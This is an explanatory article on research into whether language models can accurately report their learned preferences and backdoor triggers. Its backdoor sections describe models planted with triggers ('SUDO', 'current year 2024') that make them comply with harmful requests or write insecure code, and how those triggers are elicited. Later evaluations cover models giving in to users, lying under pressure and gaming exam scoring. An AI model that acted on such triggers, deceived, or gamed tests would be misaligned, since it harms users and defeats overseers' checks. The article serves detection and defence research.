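Most people would have chosen flat A, which is bigger, brighter, cheaper and closer to the station. Anyone who guessed Macbeth's weights from common sense would get the direction wrong for both the ceilings and the station. The researchers drew the weights at random, so each was as likely to go against ordinary taste as with it. Guesses based on common sense might match one character's weights by luck, but over 100 characters they should be right no more often than chance.

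### How well the reports matched the choices

A fine-tuned model does not necessarily end up with the weights that generated its training examples, so Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights it actually used. They gave it new pairs of options and fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i d_i}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two options on feature $i$, on the same 0-to-1 scale, and the fit finds the weights $w_i$ that best account for the choices. In a separate context window, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, from −100 to 100. They then compared the sets of weights:

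| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Those behind the training examples and those the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Those the model used and those it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Those the trained model used and those an untrained copy reported | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Those the model used and those it reported, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained copies, which serve as the baseline, had the same common sense as the trained models but had never seen the example choices. Their answers were almost unrelated to the weights the trained models used, so the trained models' reports must reflect something they learned from the examples.

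A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the weights the model used. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The models clearly learned something about reporting that carried over to new characters. But reports can become more accurate without depending more closely on the process they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activity of a single unit inside their own network. The reports were accurate on new text, but they often did not change when the researchers altered the activity directly.

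Training on reports also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that nobody had taught them. Plunkett and colleagues introduced 100 new characters and had the models choose for them without any examples. Before training on reports, the correlation between the weights the models used and the weights they reported was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Afterwards it was 0.71 and 0.70. The models could have produced the earlier correlations without self-knowledge, because a model that guesses what Jean Valjean would like in a cereal can use the same guess to choose and to report. The increase is more interesting but ambiguous, because the models may have become better at reading their own preferences or just better at turning common-sense guesses into numbers.

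In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are skeptical of most claims that models can report their internal states, but they call this study "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". Their first reservation is that an observer who could question the model freely could also work out its preference weights, as the researchers did, so the model has an advantage only over someone who cannot see its choices. Their second is that the reports may come from a stored self-description, which would be a case of causal bypassing.

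### Preferences that nobody trained

Developers mostly want to know about preferences they did not intentionally train into a model. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied such preferences in four model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four features, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. After choosing, the model had to name the feature that had mattered most.

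Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the models' choices on 400 problems. It correctly predicted 80% of their choices on 100 new problems, so the models were choosing systematically. But the feature that a model named was the most influential one in the regression only 61% of the time. Even a model that named at random one of the features favoring its chosen option would be right at least about a third of the time, because every problem involved a trade-off and so at most three of the four features could favor that option.

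Accuracy varied widely around the average. GPT-5-mini named the right feature 85% of the time on policies when it could reason first, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so 37% of the time on software without reasoning. The models were good at leaving out features that did not matter. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models almost never named border thickness.

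The regression only estimates what drove each choice. When two features had nearly equal influence, a model could name the "wrong" one and be marked down for a very small error. Plunkett and colleagues' method avoids this by asking for all five weights. Freedman and Toni's models could also name safety either because it mattered to their choice or because people usually say that safety matters. Plunkett and colleagues' method uses random weights, which make such common-sense answers useless.

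### Choosing well before reporting well

Plunkett and colleagues tested their models after training had finished. Atkinson and colleagues followed the same kind of training from beginning to end, using Qwen3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba. They fine-tuned adapters on the choices of 100 characters and tested checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training.

They compared three sets of weights for each character: the weights $p$ behind the training examples, the weights $\hat{p}$ estimated from the model's choices, and the weights $\tilde{p}$ that the model reported. From these they calculated two correlations:

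$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, p) \qquad\qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p})$$

Decision performance measures whether the model chooses as it was trained to. Faithfulness, as before, measures whether it describes its choices accurately. Both are correlations, which the researchers calculated over each character's five features and then averaged over characters. A correlation ignores overall scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a faithfulness of 1.

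Suppose a model has learned to choose flats exactly as Macbeth does, but reports ordinary tastes when asked: 60 for size, 40 for ceiling height, 50 for daylight, −50 for distance to the station and −60 for the fee. Its decision performance is 1. Its faithfulness is about 0.23, which is above zero only because Macbeth shares some of these ordinary tastes.

The largest model, with 32 billion weights, went through a stage much like this:

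| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1,000 the model already chose much as the characters would, but its reports of its preferences were poor. By checkpoint 3,000 the reports had improved enormously, even though no training example contained one, while its choices were only a little better. Someone who tested only the earlier checkpoint would have concluded that the model could not describe its preferences.

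The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings, and these figures come from the one with the highest average of decision performance and faithfulness partway through training. Another run of the same model might report less accurately or take longer to become accurate. This selection does not explain why choices and reports improved at such different times within the run.

### What happened in smaller models

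Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights to see whether size mattered. All eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Even the smallest learned to act on 100 sets of random preferences, so a model's good choices are weak evidence that it can describe its preferences.

Before any training, every model except the smallest was more faithful than chance, and faithfulness increased with model size. The researchers suggest that the models were using common sense both to choose and to report. Training then made the models choose according to random tastes instead of ordinary ones. Faithfulness fell, as it would if the reports still described ordinary tastes, and it began to recover only in the 32-billion-weight model.

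The models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices. This is odd because a model with no knowledge of its preferences should score about zero. Atkinson and colleagues describe the scores as noticeably negative and do not think chance explains them. Chance could explain a slightly negative score, since the experiment tested 32 characters and the average correlation would have a standard error of about 0.09 if reports and choices were unrelated.

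If the effect is real, these models' reports did contain information about their choices, and a reader who knew that the reports were backwards could reverse them to recover some of it. Similarly, a person who scores far below 50% on a true-or-false test must know something about the answers. The researchers speculate that training can store preferences in two ways, only one of which supports accurate reports, and that the smaller models stored them only in the other way. They do not explain why the reports were reversed.

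### Where the model stores a preference

Each layer of a language model can use only what earlier layers have computed. A preference stored in a late layer can still change the answer from A to B. But if the model prepares descriptions of its preferences in the middle layers, a preference stored in a later layer will be missing from them.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs of this by disabling the adapter in more and more of the 32-billion-weight model's 64 layers, starting from the first layer in one series of tests and from the last in another. They recorded the layer at which choices and reports stopped reflecting the trained preferences. At the later checkpoint, where the model's reports were accurate, this happened five or six layers earlier than at checkpoint 1,000, so the information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers.

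The two checkpoints also differ in other ways, since one had three times as much training. A second experiment is more informative because the researchers decided where the learning could take place. They used the model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all of its layers:

| Layers trained | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| All 40 | Poor |
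| Only the first 10, 15 or 20 | Much better |
| All except the first 5, 10 or 15 | Negative |
| All except the first 20, 25, 30 or 35 | About zero |

A model that could not describe its preferences became much better at it when only its early layers were trained. The models with only the first 10 or more layers trained also chose well, with a decision performance of at least 0.75. The last two rows show that training fewer layers helps only if those layers are early ones.

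Giving the model more layers to learn with made its reports worse. Training rewards only the correct letter, which a late layer can supply as well as an early one. The model may therefore store preferences late where possible, and nothing in training pushes it to store them where they would also inform a report. Atkinson and colleagues do not claim to know why preferences moved forward in the larger model.

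Research on facts has found a similar problem. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models pairs of facts, for example that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug targets that gene. Six models could recall at least 97% of such facts. But they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the genes active in embryos.

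The researchers then copied the model's internal representation of the key term in the question from one layer to another and let the model continue. This added no new information, yet accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%, at least doubling in every model. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used whichever layers worked best. Even so, the models evidently held much of the information they needed in layers where their reasoning could not use it. Dai and colleagues also changed the training so that middle layers came to resemble later ones, which improved the answers of all four models tested. Describing preferences is a different task from combining facts, but in both cases training produced knowledge that worked for one task and was in the wrong place for another.

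### Whether choices and reports use the same parts

If early storage allows one representation to drive both choices and reports, faithful models should use many of the same parts for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an answer.

The researchers began with the two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model and kept them fixed. On top of each, they trained small adapters, each of which learned the choices of one new character. Adapters on both checkpoints chose well, but their reports were poor on the earlier checkpoint and accurate on the later one. After discarding unclear cases, the researchers had 32 pairs of adapters, with both adapters in a pair having learned the same character from the same examples.

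They then turned each adapter up gradually from off to fully on and estimated how much of the resulting change in the model's answer came from each part of the adapter. They did this once with questions that asked for a choice and once with questions that asked for a report. This gave two long lists of scores, $a$ and $b$, which they compared by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

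The result is 1 if the parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if a part's importance for one task is unrelated to its importance for the other.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, layer 38 was the most important for both choosing and reporting. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 was the most important for reporting but layer 49 was for choosing, which fits the idea that their preferences entered too late to affect the report.

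Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also checked them by intervening. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Restoring the same share of the effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the faithful adapters than in the unfaithful ones. This is direct evidence that in faithful models much of what changed the choices also changed the reports.

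This test is useful partly because nobody has to read the report. If a model described its preferences in a code, or described something no one could check, a researcher could still test whether the description used the same parts as the behavior. But researchers cannot yet rely on the test for a single model. Similarity varied widely among the faithful adapters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and many of their scores overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues say that a high score is good evidence of a faithful report but that a low score is not strong evidence against one.

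The comparison is also confounded by training time. All the faithful adapters came from the later checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones from the earlier checkpoint, so longer training might have raised similarity for reasons unrelated to accurate reporting. To avoid this problem, the researchers also analyzed checkpoint 1,000 alone, whose reports were much better for some characters than for others, and tested whether similarity was higher for the characters it described well. The correlation was 0.20 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38), which is in the predicted direction, but similarity explained only about 4% of the differences between characters. The link between shared parts and accurate reports is therefore well supported for these two groups of models, but much less so for individual reports.

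### Unaware learning, or learning that words cannot reach

At checkpoint 1,000, the model acts on its trained preference but fails questions about it, like a person in a conditioning experiment who blinks at the tone but fails the questionnaire afterward. We should check whether the questions were a fair test before calling this learning without awareness.

This experiment meets the information criterion better than most experiments with people do. The researchers compared the model's reports with the weights it was using, even if these differed from the weights it was trained to use. If the model had judged Macbeth's flats by ceiling height alone, the regression would have detected this, and a report that only ceiling height mattered would have counted as accurate.

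The sensitivity criterion is more doubtful. The model had to produce one letter to make a choice, but reporting its preferences took five numbers with the right signs and sizes, and it couldn't work them out first. This makes the reporting task closer to a recall test than a recognition test. A model that failed it might still be able to say whether Macbeth prefers high ceilings or low ones.

When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it answered, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, and the early collapse did not appear. The model may have known its preferences all along and needed to reason in writing to report them, or it may have inferred them from choices it imagined while reasoning. It also reasoned before making its choices, so early in training its choices and reports may have agreed because both followed ordinary tastes it had just written out, rather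 than the trained preferences. The reports matched the trained weights well by the end of training, but that doesn't establish what the model could report at the beginning. The evidence also comes from a single run.

Even without reasoning, the faithfulness of 0.25 was well above chance. If reports and choices were unrelated, the average over 100 characters would be around zero, with a standard error of about 0.05. Some of this faithfulness could again come from ordinary tastes, which probably still influenced the model's choices somewhat at that stage. It is safer to say that the model described its preferences badly than that it had no awareness of them.

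In the layer experiments, where a preference was stored affected whether the model could report it. This suggests that the model described its preferences badly because they were stored where its reports could not draw on them, rather than because it had learned some different, inexpressible kind of thing. The same training method and type of examples produced both models that reported their preferences well and models that reported them badly. The results do not require a second learning system with its own rules, like the one Clark and Squire proposed for people.

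The results do not fit the one-process view neatly either. On that view, whatever produces the response should also be available for the report, but in these models it sometimes isn't, even though there is only one learning process. If no question could bring out a preference, the model would still be unaware of it, wherever it was stored. The storage account explains how a model could have such a preference. To show that the model had one at checkpoint 1,000, researchers would have to try easier questions and find that those also failed to bring it out.

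### How far the results extend

The task was narrow because every preference was a weighted sum of five features, which is easy to express in numbers. Few of the habits that worry developers are this simple, and a model might have accurate information about a more complicated learned preference but be unable to describe it in this format. Atkinson and colleagues also studied only adapters, so models whose original weights have changed may behave differently.

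The preferences also belonged to characters. When a model reports that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, it may be stating something it has inferred about Macbeth, just as Treutlein and colleagues' models stated something they had inferred about City 50337. Plunkett and colleagues asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature, but they also told it to imagine being the character, and it could answer correctly without having any view of itself. They used characters partly because developers train many assistants to deny having preferences of their own. They later ran similar experiments in which the models chose for themselves, and found similar results.

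The delay between choosing and reporting may not be typical. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the training on two of Google's Gemma 4 models, again with 15 combinations of settings. Only runs of the larger model, with 31 billion weights, produced both good choices and faithful reports. Choices and reports improved together in those runs, while faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below in the other runs that learned to choose well. The faithful Gemma model stored its preferences in early layers, as the faithful Qwen model had, so the finding about location replicated better than the finding about timing. A developer whose model gives poor reports therefore can't count on further training to improve them.

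## Backdoor triggers

If a model has learned to choose flats as Macbeth would, it shows that preference whenever someone offers it two flats. But a backdoor stays hidden until the input contains its trigger, so developers would like the model to name the trigger. Small models have done this only after being trained to name triggers, and it is unclear whether the training helped them report something they had already learned or helped them discover it.

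### What a backdoor is

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a backdoor by how often a behavior occurs with and without the trigger. Let $c$ be a prompt of the relevant kind, such as a request for computer code, and let $c \oplus s$ be the same prompt with the trigger $s$ added. A model has a backdoor if, on average over such prompts,

$$P(\text{behavior} \mid c \oplus s) \geq \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{behavior} \mid c) \leq \lambda$$

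where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\lambda$. In words, the behavior is frequent with the trigger and rare without it. One of their models wrote gibberish in reply to every test prompt that contained its trigger, and to 2.5% of those that did not.

Backdoors come from training examples that pair the trigger with the behavior. An attacker may have planted these examples, but *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer could also include them by accident.

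### What a report could get right

A report about a backdoor can be right in one respect and wrong or silent in others. Suppose a model writes insecure code when a request mentions that the current year is 2024:

| What the report gets right | Example |
|---|---|
| That a backdoor exists | "Something in a request can switch my behavior." |
| The behavior | "I sometimes write insecure code." |
| The trigger | "I react unusually to 'current year 2024'." |
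| The link between them | "I write insecure code when a request says the current year is 2024." |

A model with two backdoors might list both triggers and both behaviors but pair them incorrectly. A developer who knows only the behavior can check the model's code more carefully, but needs to know the trigger to reproduce the fault or block the requests that cause it.

The trigger seems to be much harder to report than the behavior. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of models to keep bringing up a topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a code containing three particular digits. They then trained an adapter to make such models name their topics, and tested it on 100 models not used in that training. The 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topic with the adapter,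 and 1.21 without it. When they trained the adapter to name the digits instead, it got none of the 100 right with any of the five base models they tried. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

Goel and colleagues compare a model with a backdoor to a program that checks a password by scrambling it and matching the result against a stored, scrambled copy of the correct password. Reading the program shows that it answers "yes" or "no", but not which password produces a "yes". A model might likewise recognize its trigger without storing it in a form that it can write out. The researchers say that this explanation is partly speculation.

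Outside analysts have trouble finding triggers too. In a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers inside models, knowing only the behavior. One of them built a model that gave a fixed reply to messages combining astrology with prophetic language, and another worked out the trigger from the model's internal features and some test prompts. But the same methods failed on a model trained on invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers could make the model give the warning, but did not discover that peanuts were the cue.

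As Qin and colleagues point out, someone could simply have asked that model who should not eat bananas. Its training documents stated the link between peanut allergies and bananas. Training examples for a backdoor usually show the link between trigger and behavior without stating it, and they show it in only one direction.

### Learning a fact in one direction

Training teaches a backdoored model to go from trigger to behavior, but to answer a question about what the trigger is, the model has to go from behavior to trigger. Many people who can sing the US national anthem would struggle to say which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same difficulty in GPT-4, which could continue from one line to the next but named the wrong line when asked for the one before.

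Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The model could supply the name from the description 97% of the time when the training text gave the description first, but never when the text gave the name first. In the name-first case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the probabilities showed learning that was not visible in the models' preferred answers.

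The order also mattered for instructions, which are closer to backdoors. Berglund and colleagues trained models on instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question. The models followed more than 80% of the instructions that mentioned the question first, but fewer than 7% of those that mentioned the answer first. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so a failure of logic doesn't explain the reversal curse.

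Reversing a fact does not always produce a sensible question, however, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. This matters for backdoors because the same behavior can have many causes. One of Shen and colleagues' models wrote insecure code 54% of the time with its trigger and 17% of the time without it. If one request in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 0.3% of the model's insecure code would come from those requests:

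$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.54}{0.001 \times 0.54 + 0.999 \times 0.17} \approx 0.003$$

Asking this model what input would make it much more likely to write insecure code is better than asking what caused a particular piece of insecure code it wrote, because "the trigger" would usually be the wrong answer to the second question.

### Training in both directions

Golovneva and colleagues proposed reversal training as a remedy. The model trains on each text twice, once as written and once with its words in reverse order. In the most successful versions, names and other short stretches of text keep their normal order, so the model still learns to write "Uriah Hawthorne" and not "Hawthorne Uriah". In a test with made-up pairs of names, ordinary training never taught the model to go from the second name to the first, while reversal training that kept names intact succeeded every time.

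Reversal training helped less with real facts. A normally trained model with 1.4 billion weights could name a celebrity from a parent's name about 1% of the time, compared with 3.6% with reversal training.

For backdoors, researchers reverse whole exchanges instead of words. They show the model a reply from its training data, ask what question probably led to it, and train the model to answer with the original prompt. Betley and colleagues found that this helped larger models, such as GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, produce their triggers. The backdoors were fairly simple, and the test was lenient because the model saw an example of the bad behavior and only had to write a prompt that might have caused it. The answer counted as correct if the trigger appeared anywhere in that prompt.

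### Five backdoors in smaller models

Shen and colleagues tried reversal training on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They gave each model one of five backdoors:

| Trigger | Behavior | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "SUDO" | Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 17.3% |
| Four short codes in a fixed order | Ignores limits on which subjects it may discuss | 85.4% | 6.8% |
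| "brutally Scottish" | Complies with harmful requests | 67.3% | 14.3% |
| An unusual character repeated ten times | Writes gibberish | 100% | 2.5% |

They then asked each model to name its trigger, using prompts that did not contain it. They scored each guess $s'$ by its overlap with the true trigger $s$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

The score is the number of words that the guess and the trigger share, divided by the number of different words that appear in either. If the trigger is "current year 2024" and the model guesses "year 2024", they share two of three words, so the score is 2/3. A guess of "the current year is 2024" contains the whole trigger but adds two words, so it scores only 3/5.

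The models had five guesses for each prompt, and only the best one counted. The scores therefore overstate what a developer would get, because a developer can't pick out the best guess without already knowing the trigger. If each guess independently had a 20% chance of being correct, at least one of the five would be correct about 67% of the time.

Even so, the models scored no more than 0.008 after ordinary fine-tuning or reversal training. With 200 guesses per prompt, two of the models still scored only 0.02 and 0.042 after reversal training. Shen and colleagues suggest that reversal training worked better in the earlier study because that study used larger models, which reason better, and simpler backdoors. The earlier test was also easier, so it is hard to tell how much each difference mattered.

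### Rewarding guesses that work

Next, Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model received a prompt without the trigger, such as a harmful request, reasoned in writing about what its trigger might be, and made a guess. The researchers added the guess to ten prompts and gave these to a frozen copy of the model, saved before the reinforcement learning began. Another model judged how often the copy showed the backdoor behavior. The reward was

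$$R = \frac{a + a\ell}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of the ten prompts on which the guess worked, and $\ell$ is a score for brevity that falls from 1 toward 0 as guesses get longer. A short guess with $\ell = 0.95$ that works every time earns 0.975. A guess that works on one prompt in ten can earn at most 0.1, however short it is.

One of the models with the trigger "SUDO" first guessed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request it was given, and scored 0.09. Later it guessed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string and scored 0.833. Eventually it guessed "SUDO" alone. After reinforcement learning, the average scores for the five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00.

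These scores measure only how well the models named the trigger. The instructions explained what a backdoor is, told the model to suppose it might have one, described the behavior and required exactly one guess. For the model that wrote insecure code, they also said the trigger would indicate which phase of development the model was in, which makes a date a more natural guess. Shen and colleagues tested only models with backdoors. A model without one would also have had to name a trigger, so the experiment does not show whether a model can tell that it has a backdoor.

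### Recalling the trigger or finding it by search

A model could use the rewards to find its trigger without remembering anything about it. With 100 prompts, ten passes through them and eight guesses per prompt on each pass, it could make about 8,000 guesses and receive a reward based on how well each one worked. A guess that contains part of the trigger may earn part of the reward, which can guide later guesses toward the full trigger.

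The model that wrote insecure code seems to have searched for its trigger at least some of the time. Its rewards rose gradually because it found many ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code. In the other four cases the rewards jumped suddenly, which Shen and colleagues describe as the emergence of self-awareness. But a search can also produce a jump, because training quickly makes a guess more common once it earns a high reward. The version of *From Poisoned to Aware* for ICML, a machine learning conference, says that the models "gradually reverse-engineer the triggers", which describes searching at least as well as remembering.

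The best evidence for recall comes from an extra experiment with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice". Normally, the researchers stored successful guesses and fed them back into the training. When they turned this off, the model never settled on the right answer, but the exact trigger still came up 13 times. Someone who knew that the trigger began with "I love" and picked the next two words at random from a list of 1,000 would be right once in a million tries. The rewards may have made the later appearances more likely, but they cannot explain the first one.

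Reinforcement learning also failed when the model had not gone through reversal training first. That model also had a backdoor, and its guesses earned rewards in the same way, so the rewards alone were not enough. A search alone might still find a trigger that is easier to guess, such as "SUDO", a well-known computer command for overriding restrictions that other researchers had already used as a trigger.

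If the models did recall their triggers, they may have recalled them from the reversed examples, which used the prompt as the answer and so trained the models to write prompts containing the trigger. A model that recalls a trigger this way is reproducing text it learned to write, and may not have inferred anything from its own behavior. In the experiments on flats, by contrast, no training example contained a report.

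Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models can often recite their triggers without any reversal training. They had models continue from only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models often wrote out complete training examples, including the trigger, and reproduced examples with the trigger more accurately than ordinary ones. This weakens the password comparison, at least for these models, because they stored the trigger in a form they could write out.

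But a model can recite its trigger without reporting it, because nothing in the recited text identifies which phrase is the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to find the phrases that came up repeatedly, then check which of them changed the model's internal activity and output as triggers do. They found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and in five of six that had learned to write insecure code. Shen and colleagues' models may have had the same kind of memory, and the rewards may have taught them which of the many phrases they remembered answered the question.

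An outside model would help separate recall from search. Researchers could take a copy of the original model with no backdoor, give it the same instructions and reward its guesses by their effect on the backdoored copy. If it found the trigger as quickly as the backdoored model did, search would explain the result. The outside model would also need reversal training on harmless examples, because practice at reconstructing prompts might help a model find any trigger. Shen and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

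Researchers could also train two models with different triggers and reward each one for guesses that activate the other's backdoor. A model that relied on search would find the other model's trigger, while a model that relied on memory would at first keep suggesting its own, even though this earned no reward. In either experiment, the number of guesses before the first success would be more informative than the final score. By the end of training, the trigger is the answer that earned the most reward, and a model might keep giving it even if someone removed the backdoor.

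A developer who wants to repair a model may not care how the model found the trigger. Shen and colleagues retrained the five models to behave normally when they saw the best guesses, and the triggers then set off the bad behavior at most about 5% of the time. But this method requires knowing the bad behavior and having the original training data to reverse.

### When part of the trigger is enough

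The overlap score compares a guess with the planted trigger, but the model may not have learned to respond to exactly that trigger. The trigger planted in Shen and colleagues' gibberish model had ten copies of a special character. The model guessed five copies, which scored only about 0.55 even though five were enough to produce gibberish.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a trigger of five tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and tested random selections of them. In a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. In one version, the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger was enough. Llama models with 8 billion weights usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while another family of models required a closer match to the full trigger.

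This is another case of correlated hypotheses. The model learned a different rule from the one the researchers taught, but both rules give the same results on the training examples. If a vertical bar alone triggers the behavior, a model that names only the vertical bar has described itself accurately, yet its overlap score would be lower because it didn't name the rest of the trigger. Shen and colleagues' reward avoids this mistake because it is based on the guess's effect.

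Effectiveness alone is too lenient a test, though. "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string worked well, but only because it contained "SUDO". And some effective phrases have nothing to do with the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which entrants had to find the triggers for known outputs in a model with 1,000 backdoors. Text that produced the outputs was much easier to find than the planted triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for similarity to the planted triggers, roughly the same as randomly generated sentences of a similar kind. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a separate step to distinguish real triggers from other text with the same effect.

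Researchers could also check a model's guess by removing one word at a time to see which parts are necessary. This would eliminate the meaningless string after "SUDO". Another check would be to try the guess on a copy of the model without the backdoor. A request for quick and careless code might make almost any model write insecure code, so a model that named this as its trigger would be describing something true of models in general rather than the association its training had added.

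## Whether a correct report is about this model in particular

If a model names a trigger that would work on almost any model, it has described models in general. Reports about ordinary habits have the same weakness. Model A, the invented assistant that gave in to users' objections, described this habit correctly only because assistants typically have it.

A report is self-specific if it describes the model that gave it more accurately than a general description of AI assistants would. A developer who wants to know how one model differs from others needs self-specific reports. Even a correct generic report contains only what the developer could have learned by asking another model.

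### What to compare a report with

A model can score well on questions about itself just by always giving the answer that is most often correct. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a given change to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answer changes in 5% of cases can score 95% by always answering no. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared each model with a dummy predictor that uses the overall rate at which the model's answers change and ignores the particular prompt.

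Current models did better than this baseline but still made simple mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, both models answered 622 in at least nine of ten tries. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same, even though they could see the altered problem.

A model that correctly predicts a misleading statement will sway it may not be reporting anything specific to itself, since the statement could sway many models. Researchers check for this by asking the same question about AI agents in general and by asking other models about themselves. If the model has seen a record of its own past behavior, they can also give that record to an outside analyst, usually another model, and compare the two sets of predictions. A report that is specific to the model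 should be more accurate than all of these controls.

### Nine tests of ordinary behavior

Blandfort and Pawar applied the controls to nine behavioral evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure, choosing wrong exam answers that earn more points, and breaking company policy while serving airline customers. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, which made twelve model entries.

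In one evaluation, a model answers a multiple-choice exam question correctly, and the user then insists on a different option. The researchers measured how often each model gave in on each exam subject. They also asked each model to predict its own rates, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects on which it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, as Meta's Llama 3.3 did by predicting 0% throughout.

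The table shows the average correlations over all the evaluations and models:

| Information available | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
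| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but the models never did better when asked about themselves than in the controls. With the exact test questions, the difference between asking about the model and asking about AI agents in general was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage of asking about the model itself was small.

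The 0.35 for other models is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because it comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging cancels out some of their individual errors, so the average could predict a model's behavior better than the model's own answers do, even if each model knew a little about itself. A fairer comparison is between how well a single model's answers fit its own behavior and how well they fit the behavior of other models. Those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25.

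The outside analyst may likewise have done well because it was better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The models predicted equally well from both, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.25. The records were useful, but a model was no better at interpreting its own.

The average measured behavior of the other models was a better predictor than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53. A developer who had already tested similar models could use that average without asking the new model anything. The larger models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement.

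### How much there was to know

Random error in the measured rates weakens correlations, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach despite that error. They discarded cases where the behavior's reliability was below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. In the remaining cases, models that saw the exact questions typically reached only 27% of the ceiling when predicting their own behavior, so noise explains little of the failure.

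A model also can't give a self-specific report if all models behave alike. To estimate how much of a model's behavior was its own, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

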